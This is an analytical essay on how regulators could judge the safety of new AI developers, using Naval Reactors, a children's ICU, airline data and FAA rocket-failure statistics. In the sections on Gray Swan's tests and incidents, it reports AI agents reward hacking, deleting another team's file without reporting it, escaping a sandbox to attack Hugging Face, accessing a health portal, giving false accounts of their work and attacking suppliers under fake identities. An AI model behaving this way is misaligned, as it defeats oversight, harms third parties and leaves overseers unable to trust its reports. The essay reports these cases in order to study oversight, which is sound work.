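Optimists can reply that the defences held every time. Leveson and colleagues concede that the same near misses fit either reading, and complain that neither side has offered a systematic way to settle the matter. But the near misses show that outsiders can badly misjudge an organization if they know only its accidents. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns against inferring future safety from the absence of nuclear detonations in cities since 1945. It uses the example of a Thanksgiving turkey, whose daily meals give it no hint that it will be killed for the holiday.

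A clean record means more when there have been many chances to fail. Setting the arresting cables on aircraft carriers a million times without losing an aircraft is strong evidence that crews do that task reliably. Releasing three AI models without a disaster might just be good luck. An established developer's record may therefore deserve less credit than it gets.

### The Navy's reactor programme

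Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the nuclear reactors in American warships, is probably the best-known attempt to build a reliable organization from scratch. A few naval officers under Hyman Rickover started it in 1946. Within seven years it was running the country's first power reactor, a land-based prototype for the submarine Nautilus. Krahn, in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, credits it with building and safely operating more reactors than any other American programme. Krahn used to work there and was recommending its methods to the Department of Energy, so the account is friendly.

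Much of the success came from how Naval Reactors chose and trained people. Rickover interviewed every candidate for headquarters and every officer for the ships. Trainees studied theory for six months and then spent six months operating a real reactor, with written and oral exams and emergency drills. About 10% failed academically, despite the careful selection. Those who passed had to qualify again on their own ship. Rickover also fought the Navy's custom of moving officers every three or four years, because he thought nobody could master a nuclear job in that time.

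Little of this existed at the start. The first recruits came from other nuclear projects and the Navy's engineering corps, but screening was poor, the results were mixed, and Rickover let some of them go. Laboratory staff trained the first two submarine crews because the Navy had no nuclear school. The programme did not rely mainly on people it had trained itself until the 1960s. It began operating reactors long before its staffing system matured, with Rickover and the senior engineers supervising closely. This is somewhat encouraging for new AI developers, but Naval Reactors also had advantages that few of them will share. It could choose from the Navy's best people, it had a government budget, and no rival was about to launch a competing submarine. It also took seven years to start its first reactor, whereas Thinking Machines released its first model about a year and a half after it was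 founded.

In a 1995 study, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued that the nuclear submarines were reliable because culture and formal controls reinforced each other. The controls also helped the programme outlast its founder, Rickover. When he left in 1982, a presidential order set out the director's powers and an eight-year term, and Congress later wrote them into law.

The Navy's reliability with reactors did not extend to everything around them. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe carrying seawater failed. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014) explains that the Navy then created a separate programme, SUBSAFE, to make sure that hulls stay watertight and that crews can recover from flooding. The carrier Enterprise also had an excellent record on landings but ran aground off San Diego. Karlene Roberts, one of the Berkeley group, later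 acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units the group studied did not necessarily represent the larger organizations around them. An inspector who finds that an AI developer protects its model weights well should therefore not assume that it also tests its models well.

### An intensive care unit that lost its reliability

A children's intensive care unit in the United States shows how reliability can disappear. Two physicians ran it on high-reliability principles for 11 years. Bedside nurses and respiratory therapists could make urgent decisions, any team member could question a child's care, and the leaders refused to blame individuals after a bad outcome. After three children died during transport to the hospital within six months in 1993, the transport director required that any child who might stop breathing get a breathing tube before the journey. In 1996 the unit transported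 871 children without an adverse event.

*A case of the birth and death of a high reliability healthcare organisation* (Roberts, Madsen and colleagues, 2005) reports that the unit's death rate in 1996 was 5.2%, compared with 7.8% in a study of other large units. The comparison isn't adjusted for how ill the children were. The unit's staff needed several years to learn to recognize a child who looked stable but was still in danger.

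Then both physicians left within a year of each other. Although several of their successors had worked under the old system, the new leaders thought it unsafe to let bedside staff make decisions and returned authority to the doctors. Therapists could no longer suggest treatments, and more of them quit. Discharged patients began to return within 48 hours. The unit took on new services in the same period, which may account for part of the decline, and there was no comparison hospital. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the practices depended on two people with the authority to protect them.

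*Mitigating Hazards Through Continuing Design* (Madsen, Desai and colleagues, 2006) describes how the unit's founders kept designing it and constantly had to shield it from a hospital that worked differently. A safety team inside a commercial AI company could need similar protection. A regulator might ask who protects the team, and what would happen if that person resigned.

### Can a new company borrow what it lacks?

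Founders who leave an established company take some of its routines with them. Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues found in 2004 that disk-drive companies started by a maker's former employees were more likely to survive if that maker was highly capable when the founders left. Damon Phillips found that Silicon Valley law firms also gained from what their founders brought from earlier firms. He later found that founders whose old firms had women in leading positions were more likely to promote women themselves. Founders therefore seem to copy how their old employer treated people as well as its technical methods, and may copy its faults too.

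None of these researchers measured accidents. Naval Reactors' first recruits were disappointing, which suggests that experience in a related field is not enough. The doctors who stayed in the intensive care unit show that people can work in a reliable organization for years without adopting its methods. A start-up founded by a veteran of a leading AI lab will therefore probably inherit the lab's safety routines only if it also hires people who ran them.

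Early habits may offer another shortcut, because they tend to last. Sociologists call this imprinting. An organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short formative period and keeps them after the surroundings change. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley and found that the founders' first ideas about how to hire and manage people had lasting effects. Companies that changed their approach lost more staff, and later work found that they were also more likely to fail. At Naval Reactors, the two six-month courses dated from the programme's early years and were still in place when Krahn wrote.

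If safety habits work in the same way, a regulator has good reason to intervene early, when those habits are easiest to set. But imprinting can also preserve useless habits. *Organizing for Reliability* retells an army story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain, until a veteran of the First World War recognized that one soldier was holding horses that were no longer there. Imprinting also has limits. The founders' vision was the most stable part of the intensive care unit's design, yet it did not last long after they left.

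A newcomer can also learn from failures. In a 2010 study of the world's orbital rocket launches, Madsen and Desai found that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the knowledge longer. But a regulator can't let a company learn to be safe by having accidents. It would be far better for the company to learn from other companies' accidents.

In a 2002 study, Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan examined how American airlines learned from accidents and incidents. Airlines with a broad range of operations learned from other airlines' experience. Specialized airlines learned mainly from their own accidents and incidents, and learned more when these had varied causes, probably because a mixture of causes made it harder to blame the pilot and stop investigating. Many AI start-ups have a single product, so they may resemble the specialized airlines, though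 the comparison is loose. Airlines could also read detailed public investigations of one another's crashes, whereas a new AI developer can learn from its competitors' failures only if they disclose them. It also needs staff experienced enough to see how those failures might apply to its own models.

These shortcuts can probably spare a new company some mistakes, but its staff still need practice. James Reason observes in *Achieving a safe culture* that safety cultures develop gradually, in response to local conditions, past events, leaders and the mood of the workforce. A company with good advisers can write all its procedures in a month and still have nobody who has used them under pressure.

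### What an inspector could check on the first day

An inspector can learn more from people than from documents. Naval Reactors examined its operators orally and in drills, and an inspector could do the same at an AI company. The inspector could ask several junior engineers, separately, what they would do if they found a dangerous capability the night before a release. If their answers differ, the company has no working routine, even if its manual describes one. The inspector could also plant a known fault in a test version of a model and see who notices it, whom they tell and whether anyone stops the release. A company that expects the exercise may perform better than usual, so the inspector will have to gather some of the evidence later.

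| | What an inspector can observe on the first day | What only time reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Who checks a release decision, whom they report to, and whether their methods differ from the developers' own | Whether the checkers still object when a launch is late |
| Near misses | A way to report them, a rule against punishment, and a person with the job of acting on reports | What happens to the first employee who reports an expensive mistake |
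| Deference to expertise | Which staff may halt a training run or release, and whether they know it | Whether anyone uses that power, and whether managers back them |
| Training | How staff perform in a surprise drill | Whether drills continue when money or time runs short |
| Slack | A successful rehearsal of restricting or withdrawing a model | Whether the company will do it to a popular product |
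| Inherited routines | Which employees have run safety work before, and what they did | Whether the routines survive when those employees leave |

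## Have new AI developers been less safe than established ones?

A few AI companies have now been releasing models long enough for their records to include some things an inspector could not have seen when they started. Comparisons between these companies are less precise than comparisons between airlines, because nobody publishes AI incidents per million conversations, and the largest developers have far more users and so more chances for something to go wrong. But outsiders have graded the companies' safety practices and tested their models, and the dates when each company published its safety policies are easy to check.

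### Grades and safety frameworks

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and the handling of serious incidents. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The table shows the index's grades, each company's age and the date of its first safety framework, a published statement of which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. People disagree about which early models were at the frontier, so "first model" here means ChatGPT or the company's first public competitor to it.

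| Company | Started | First model | First safety framework | Grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | March 2023 | September 2023 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | November 2022 | December 2023 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | March 2023 | May 2024 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 2004 | July 2023 | February 2025 | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | 2019 | March 2023 | None by June 2026 | D- (0.88) |
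| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | April 2023 | None by June 2026 | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | 2023 | November 2023 | August 2025 | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | November 2023 | None by June 2026 | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | 2023 | September 2023 | No full one by June 2026 | F (0.33) |

The institute points out that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. They are also the three youngest, as Stinchcombe's theory would predict. Across all nine companies, though, age and score are only loosely related. Their rank correlation is 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the older company always scores higher. With so few companies, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Among the top four, the younger company always scores higher, from Anthropic, the youngest, down to Meta, the oldest.

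The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. One indicator was whether a company had answered the institute's survey, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had not. Some of their low scores may therefore reflect limited disclosure more than unsafe practices, although a regulator could reasonably treat limited disclosure as a bad sign.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. The older companies had released models before there was any example to copy. xAI launched its chatbot Grok two months after the first framework appeared, and still took 21 months to publish its own. But Meta, which has far more staff and lawyers, took 19 months. New companies can write frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including Magic, a small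 coding start-up that published its policy before it had released any frontier model.

### xAI since 2023

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and *Timeline of Grok* dates Grok's launch to that November. xAI is the only American company in the table founded after ChatGPT's release.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework. Critics complained that it lacked specific measures for reducing risk and applied only to models that xAI was not yet developing (TipRanks, *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*). xAI then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version (Wiggers, 2025, *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*). In July it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety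 reports*). Google and OpenAI had also drawn criticism for rushed tests and late reports (Dataconomy), but xAI did not publish its first model card until August 2025.

The final framework came out the same month. One of its rules allowed xAI to release a model as long as it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That is a very lenient standard of honesty. A critique titled *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe.

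At the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) issued a new version of its framework and said it complied with California's disclosure law, which took effect days later. The law may have prompted the revision, though xAI had already published a framework without that requirement. Despite these written policies, Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" in its January *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) because of poor age checks and failing content moderation.

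xAI's grades have not improved with age. It received a D in mid-2025, level with Meta, as Stocktwits reported, and another D that December. By July 2026 it had an F and had fallen from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about release. The drop may exaggerate the decline, because the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and xAI's 0.65 is only just below a D-. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it could not consider the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. Still, nothing in these grades resembles the safety learning curve that Corsi and Fanara described in trucking.

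### DeepSeek and Anthropic as newcomers

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023, and within about 18 months its models came close to the best American ones. By June 2026 it still had no published safety framework. Reviewers made the same complaint about Z.ai and Alibaba, which are older. They wrote that the ratings of all three companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment, and criticized them for leaving the most extreme risks to the government. DeepSeek's missing framework may therefore have more to do with where it is based than with its age.

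Anthropic is the best example of a newcomer that did well on safety. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it published its safety framework six months after releasing its first model. It has ranked first since the Future of Life Institute's earliest index, in 2024, when Meta was the only company to fail, according to a forum post titled *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

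Anthropic and xAI both began with researchers from leading labs, so a regulator could not have told from their founders' CVs which would take safety more seriously. One difference is that Anthropic's founders included Daniela Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. This difference fits the evidence from Naval Reactors and the intensive care unit that a new organization needs people who have run safety work as well as people who know the technology.

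### Gray Swan's test of cheating

The grades mostly cover what companies write and promise. Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, tests the models themselves, and in December 2026 it launched a public tracker of the results. One of its 17 benchmarks tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools. It measures how often they get a good score by cheating, which is known as reward hacking.

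According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test, and Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

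| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

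Google, one of the most experienced developers, has the worst score, although Grok's result fits the expectation that newcomers are less safe. Google's models also differ by 55 percentage points, more than the gap between Grok and OpenAI's best model. A regulator could not have predicted much about any one of Google's models from the company's age or past record. Young companies differ too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer that also started in 2023, had a lower rate than xAI, though InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, ranks Moonshot's model among the worst.

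The test is too small to rank the best-performing models. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between those models and Grok is far too wide to be due to chance, but a different test can produce a different order. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, while attackers who had 15 attempts hijacked a model from Nvidia, a company more than 30 years old, 94.3% of the time. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.7 in September, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promised the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". That could be true of safeguards against misuse by customers, even though the agent cheated in half of its runs.

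Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The results may be sound, but a regulator deciding whether to admit a competitor of OpenAI would also need tests from someone else.

### Incidents at the established companies

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. In June, another OpenAI agent had gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. According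 to Stanciuc, OpenAI later suspended tool-use training for its most capable models.

Established developers other than OpenAI have had such problems too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tried five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five cheated and that, when testers asked afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In a separate covert test by GAO, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced feasible attack plans, though GAO did not publish which result came from which company (Bot Mutiny, *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans*, 2026).

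A simple count of known incidents would probably make OpenAI look more dangerous than DeepSeek, partly because OpenAI has more capable models and more of them in use, and partly because outsiders learn more about companies that give them access. In early 2026, METR examined 44 incidents of misbehaviour by AI agents for a study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). DeepSeek and xAI did not take part, so a regulator who relied on that study would find nothing against them. The reverse was true in the airline data, where the FAA inspected new large airlines more often than old ones.

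The established companies have also broken promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. In some cases the pledge now depends on what competitors do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold models back even at a cost.

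### Does a cancelled launch count against a developer?

OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, the clearest recent case of a developer doing so. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but more deceptive. Stanciuc reports that it sometimes gave a false account of its work and did not reliably stay within what users had authorized.

The failed tests reflect badly on OpenAI's training methods, which had made the model less honest than the one before, but the cancellation reflects well on its checks, because staff found the problem and managers acted on it. Suppose two companies each train ten models, two of which are unsafe. One company catches both and cancels them, while the other releases both without noticing the problem. A regulator who treated cancellations as failures would prefer the second company and encourage developers to hide bad test results.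 For the same reason, the officers on the Carl Vinson were right to commend the sailor who reported a lost tool.

OpenAI still deserves only limited credit. It confirmed the story after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so the episode is better evidence of restraint than of candour. OpenAI may also have given up little, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and by December had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

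GPT-6 Astra also behaved worryingly in simulations before its release. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and used fake identities to deceive developers. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, so the results overstate what the released model would do. But OpenAI did release the model, and a regulator should consider the launches that went ahead as well as the one that didn't go ahead.

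### Explanations other than age

Leadership probably explains more of the difference between Anthropic and xAI than age does, since both were young companies with experienced researchers. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for years, so a founder's stated concern is evidently not enough to make a company safe. However, this explanation is hard to test because "leadership" can easily become a label for any difference the other explanations don't account for.

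Lack of money can't explain xAI's safety record, because the company raised tens of billions of dollars and is now part of SpaceX. It can't explain Meta's either. It could matter more for Mistral and DeepSeek, which have had less to spend on safety staff.

The effects of nationality and open release are difficult to separate. All three Chinese companies in the index scored below 0.9, whatever their age, and all three publish their model weights. Mistral also publishes its weights, and Meta did for most of its time in AI. A developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, so it will do badly on some safety measures however long it has been in business. But in Gray Swan's test, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are both closed, cheated more than any of the open-weight models.

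Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Sorting them only by whether they are young or old, rich or poor, Chinese or not, open or closed, and well or badly led gives 32 possible combinations, at least 23 of which would have no company. The index also leaves out newcomers that have yet to release anything, such as Safe Superintelligence, so it covers only newcomers that grew quickly enough to attract attention.

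Even a few cases can show that regulators shouldn't judge developers by age alone, though. Anthropic and xAI were both new entrants in 2023, so a regulator using that rule would have treated them the same. If the regulator had instead asked each for a safety framework and test results with its first model, it would have been able to tell them apart within months.

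## How can a regulator estimate risk when there is no record?

When a case has no history of its own, statisticians usually use the history of similar cases, which they call a reference class. The FAA, which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, does this for new companies. For each launch, it must estimate how likely the rocket is to fail and endanger people on the ground. A company's first rocket has no past failures to count, so the agency counts the failures of other new companies' rockets.

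### Scoring a first launch

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports that between 1980 and 2002, operators that had never had a successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts with new single-use rockets, or 73%. Experienced developers, meaning those that had already built a rocket with an estimated failure probability of 33% or less, failed in 5 of 18, or 28%.

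Eleven launches are too few to pin down a failure rate, so the FAA allows for error. It calculates a 60% two-sided confidence interval and takes the upper end. For x failures in n launches, that is the failure probability p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 20% of the time:

Σ (i = 0 to x) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.20

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i launches out of n. Solving this gives a starting estimate of about 0.86 for the beginner and 0.40 for the experienced developer. The FAA can adjust these figures, for example if a company's quality control is unusually good or bad.

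After two flights, the FAA uses the rocket's own record instead of the other companies' history. It also switches from the upper end of the interval to the midpoint. The estimated probability of failure is 0.28 for a rocket with two successful flights, 0.50 for one with a success and a failure, and 0.72 for one with two failures. After eight flights without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.09.

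The weak point is how sharply the estimate falls after the second flight. A new company's estimated failure probability drops from 0.86 to 0.28 if both flights succeed, the same figure an experienced company's new rocket would get. Yet a company whose rockets fail 73% of the time would still succeed on both flights about 7% of the time.

The method was still better than the FAA's 2000 proposal, which assigned every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. A new developer whose rocket had failed on all of its first 14 flights would have received the same estimate as an experienced developer whose rocket had succeeded on all 14.

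### Which companies count as similar?

In August 2025 the FAA published newer draft guidance for comment. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* lists what makes two rockets similar enough for one's record to be used in estimating the other's risk. The list includes the hardware, the developer's experience and the maturity of its safety programme. A reviewer would consider how independent the safety staff are and how much authority they have, how the company trains people and audits its work, how often staff change, and its safety culture. An inspector could check many similar things at an AI company on the first day.

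In the draft's newer figures, new operators failed in 19 of 67 early flights of new rockets, or 28%. The FAA divided these flights into three groups by whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand new. One group failed in 10 of 14 flights, and the other two failed in 4 of 27 and 5 of 26. The worst group presumably consists of companies with neither experience nor a proven engine, because the draft describes "brand new" developers that way elsewhere. The remaining newcomers failed only 17% of the time, so most of the failures came from a minority that a regulator could have identified in advance.

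Anyone can find a group that looks bad by dividing data in enough ways. The FAA therefore wants a logical reason for each division and a statistical test of whether the groups really differ. In this example the 10-in-14 group passes the test, but the other two overlap too much to count as separate groups. The figures cover only experience and engines, so the case for including safety culture depends more on judgement.

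Even for experienced developers, the failure rate depends on which developers and rockets are counted. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found that experienced developers had failed in 15 of 151 early flights of new rockets. That is 10%, compared with the FAA's 28%, and both figures are defensible. Cross and Vesely counted a developer as experienced only after at least five successes. They also counted a significantly modified version of an old rocket as new, so their list includes many variants of the Delta and Atlas.

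Cross and Vesely also give partial credit for proven parts. They estimate that a hypothetical new rocket has a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight, or about 9% if its solid boosters and upper-stage engines come from earlier rockets. An AI developer that builds on an existing architecture, as Thinking Machines did with DeepSeek-V3, might claim similar credit, though it could inherit the older model's flaws.

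A company might prefer to submit its own engineering estimate. Cross and Vesely, who both worked for NASA, warn that such estimates typically describe a mature rocket, after engineers have found and fixed its early defects. The real chance of failure on a first flight can be ten times higher. A new AI developer's calculation of its own risk would deserve the same suspicion.

### Does a record carry over to the next model?

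Under the FAA's draft, a redesign or a change of developer can make a rocket's past flights count for less or not at all. The draft weights past flights from 0 for no similarity to 1 for full equivalence. Small changes, such as a refined guidance program, leave the record intact, but a new stage, a different type of propulsion or a large gain in performance can reduce the weight or make the flights irrelevant. The draft lists SpaceX's Falcon 9 v1.1 as an example of a significant upgrade, even though its predecessor had almost the same name.

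If AI regulators adopted this rule, a leading lab's next major model would lose much of the benefit of its predecessors' clean records. A model trained from scratch with far more computing power is closer to a new rocket stage than to a refined guidance program. Models from the same lab can also behave differently. OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the model before it, and Google's models differed enormously in Gray Swan's cheating test. The lab would still count as an experienced developer, so in rocket terms its new model would start with a failure probability of about 0.40, compared with 0.86 for a beginner's and 0.09 for a rocket with eight clean flights. Regulators would therefore have to examine the experienced lab's new model closely too.

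Labs could fairly object that they change their models so often that they would never build up a record. A regulator could partly solve this by giving a model's earlier record a weight between 0 and 1, so that a lightly modified model keeps most of its history. Deciding what counts as a light modification is harder, because a model can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters if its developer removes a safeguard or lets it control other computers.

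Researchers on driverless cars have a similar problem, because the software keeps changing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using an old version's safe operation as evidence about a new version, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. An AI developer could support that assumption by running its old and new models through the same tests, but it would need separate evidence on any ability that the old model lacked.

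### One risk limit with different exposure

An estimate of 0.86 doesn't stop a beginner from launching. eCFR's *Part 450—Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), the government's online text of the binding rule, sets the same limit for every operator. The expected number of casualties among the general public must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. In simplified form, that number is

expected casualties = p × c

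where p is the probability of failure and c is the number of casualties to expect if the rocket does fail. A full analysis adds up many kinds of failure at different points in the flight. With the limit fixed, a higher p requires a lower c.

| | Estimated chance of failure | Most casualties allowed per failure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner's first rocket | 0.86 | 1 in 8,600 |
| Experienced developer's new rocket | 0.40 | 1 in 4,000 |
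| Rocket with eight clean flights | 0.09 | 1 in 900 |

The beginner must therefore expose people to less than half as much danger per failure as an experienced developer does. It can launch over the ocean, clear people from the area below or install a system that destroys the rocket if it strays. This lets the FAA license rockets it expects to fail, so a company with no record can start building one.

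A separate rule covers accidents that could hurt several people at once. Operators must have a way to abort the flight, show that a failure would cause very few casualties, or show that the rocket is highly reliable. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that the FAA proposed changes in November 2026 to how operators meet this rule. None of them would alter the 1-in-10,000 limit.

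An AI regulator could also hold all developers to one standard of public risk and let newcomers meet it by exposing fewer people to their models. For harms to users, such as dangerous medical advice, a newcomer could start with fewer users. Limiting the number of users works less well for harms to outsiders, because a single customer might cause a disaster with a model that can help make a biological weapon. To reduce the risk of such harms, the newcomer would have to limit what the model can do and who can use it, and keep its weights private.

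AI regulators also can't rely on physics as the FAA does. Engineers can calculate where a rocket's debris will fall and how many people live there, but nobody can calculate the harm from an AI model's failure with similar confidence. An AI regulator could use the FAA's approach to decide which developers need tighter limits, but it could not honestly claim to have kept expected casualties below 1 in 10,000.

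### What a clean record proves

Exposure can grow as a company's record improves, but a short clean record proves surprisingly little. Suppose each release has the same probability p of causing a serious incident, and that releases don't affect one another. The chance of n clean releases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a developer has made ten releases without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on its risk of causing one is about 26% per release. A developer whose true risk was 26% would still get through ten releases without an incident about one time in 20. After three releases without an incident, the bound is 63%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1% takes 299 incident-free releases, or about 75 years at four a year.

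The true risk may well be far below the bound. But a regulator who says that a company "has proved itself" after ten releases is relying on evidence other than the number of releases without an incident, such as what inspectors have seen of its procedures. The formula also assumes that someone would notice an incident, which is less certain at a company that outsiders rarely examine, such as DeepSeek.

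A developer that has handled billions of conversations has a much larger sample than ten releases, and for some harms that sample is good evidence. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations for dangerous medical advice and find none, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. However, conversations with one model share its flaws, so they are much weaker evidence about the company's next model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses a related problem in software, where an assessor who treats linked tests as independent can be overconfident.

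### Weighing a company's record against its reference class

A regulator doesn't have to choose between the reference class and the company's own record. Bayesian updating starts from an estimate based on the class, known as the prior, and revises it as the company's own results come in. Insurers use a simple version when a customer has only a short history of claims:

estimate = Z × (own rate) + (1 − Z) × (class rate), where Z = n/(n + k)

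Here n is the number of releases, and insurers call Z the credibility of the company's own record. The constant k is the number of releases at which the company's record and the class count equally. Insurers calculate k by dividing the typical random variation in one company's results by the variation in underlying risk between companies. The more alike the companies in the class are, the larger k is, and the more releases a company needs before its own record counts for much.

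In its 2005 guide, the FAA accepts a version of this method for rockets with at least two flights. The calculation starts with one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights, equivalent to a class rate of 50% and a k of 2. After eight flights without a failure, Z is 0.8 and the estimated failure rate is 10%, close to the 9% from the FAA's main method.

The 2025 draft favors Bayesian updating and continues to use data on similar rockets after the second flight. Suppose a beginner belongs to the group that failed in 10 of 14 flights, and the FAA gives those flights full weight. After two successful flights, the combined record is 10 failures in 16, or 63%, compared with 28% under the 2005 method. After eight successful flights, it is still 45%, compared with 9% under the 2005 method. Full weight is probably too harsh by then, and the draft lets an operator stop using the group's data once its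 own rocket has a long enough history to show that it is different.

The next table applies the formula to AI. All the inputs are invented, including the class rate of 20%, which is the share of new developers' releases assumed to cause a serious incident.

| Company's own record | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No releases | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 releases, all clean | 6.7% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
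| 10 releases, all clean | 3.3% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 releases, 1 serious incident | 23.3% | 21.4% | 20.5% |

The formula can also account for a redesign. The company with ten clean releases and a k of 10 might make its next model so different that each earlier release should get a weight of only 0.3. The ten releases would then count as three, and the estimate would rise from 10% to about 15%.

The choice of k matters, but nobody has enough data on AI developers to calculate it. The contrast between Anthropic and xAI suggests that new developers differ a great deal, which would make k small. If so, a regulator should give weight to a newcomer's own record fairly soon, whether good or bad.

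A regulator who can't settle on one prior can use the most pessimistic of the plausible ones. Salako (2025) works out the mathematics for safety-critical software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. In the table, the regulator would use 18.2% for the company with four clean releases and 23.3% for the one with an incident. The drawback is that good companies wait longer for recognition.

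### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

For a catastrophe, even a 1% risk per release would be far too high. Aircraft makers have tried to meet much stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed why testing alone can't confirm that complex software meets such targets.

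Suppose a program fails at random at a constant rate, and the tester begins with no idea what the rate is. If the program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so to have an even chance of a billion further hours without failure, the tester must first observe a billion hours without failure. That would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the gap between practical testing and a billion hours is enormous.

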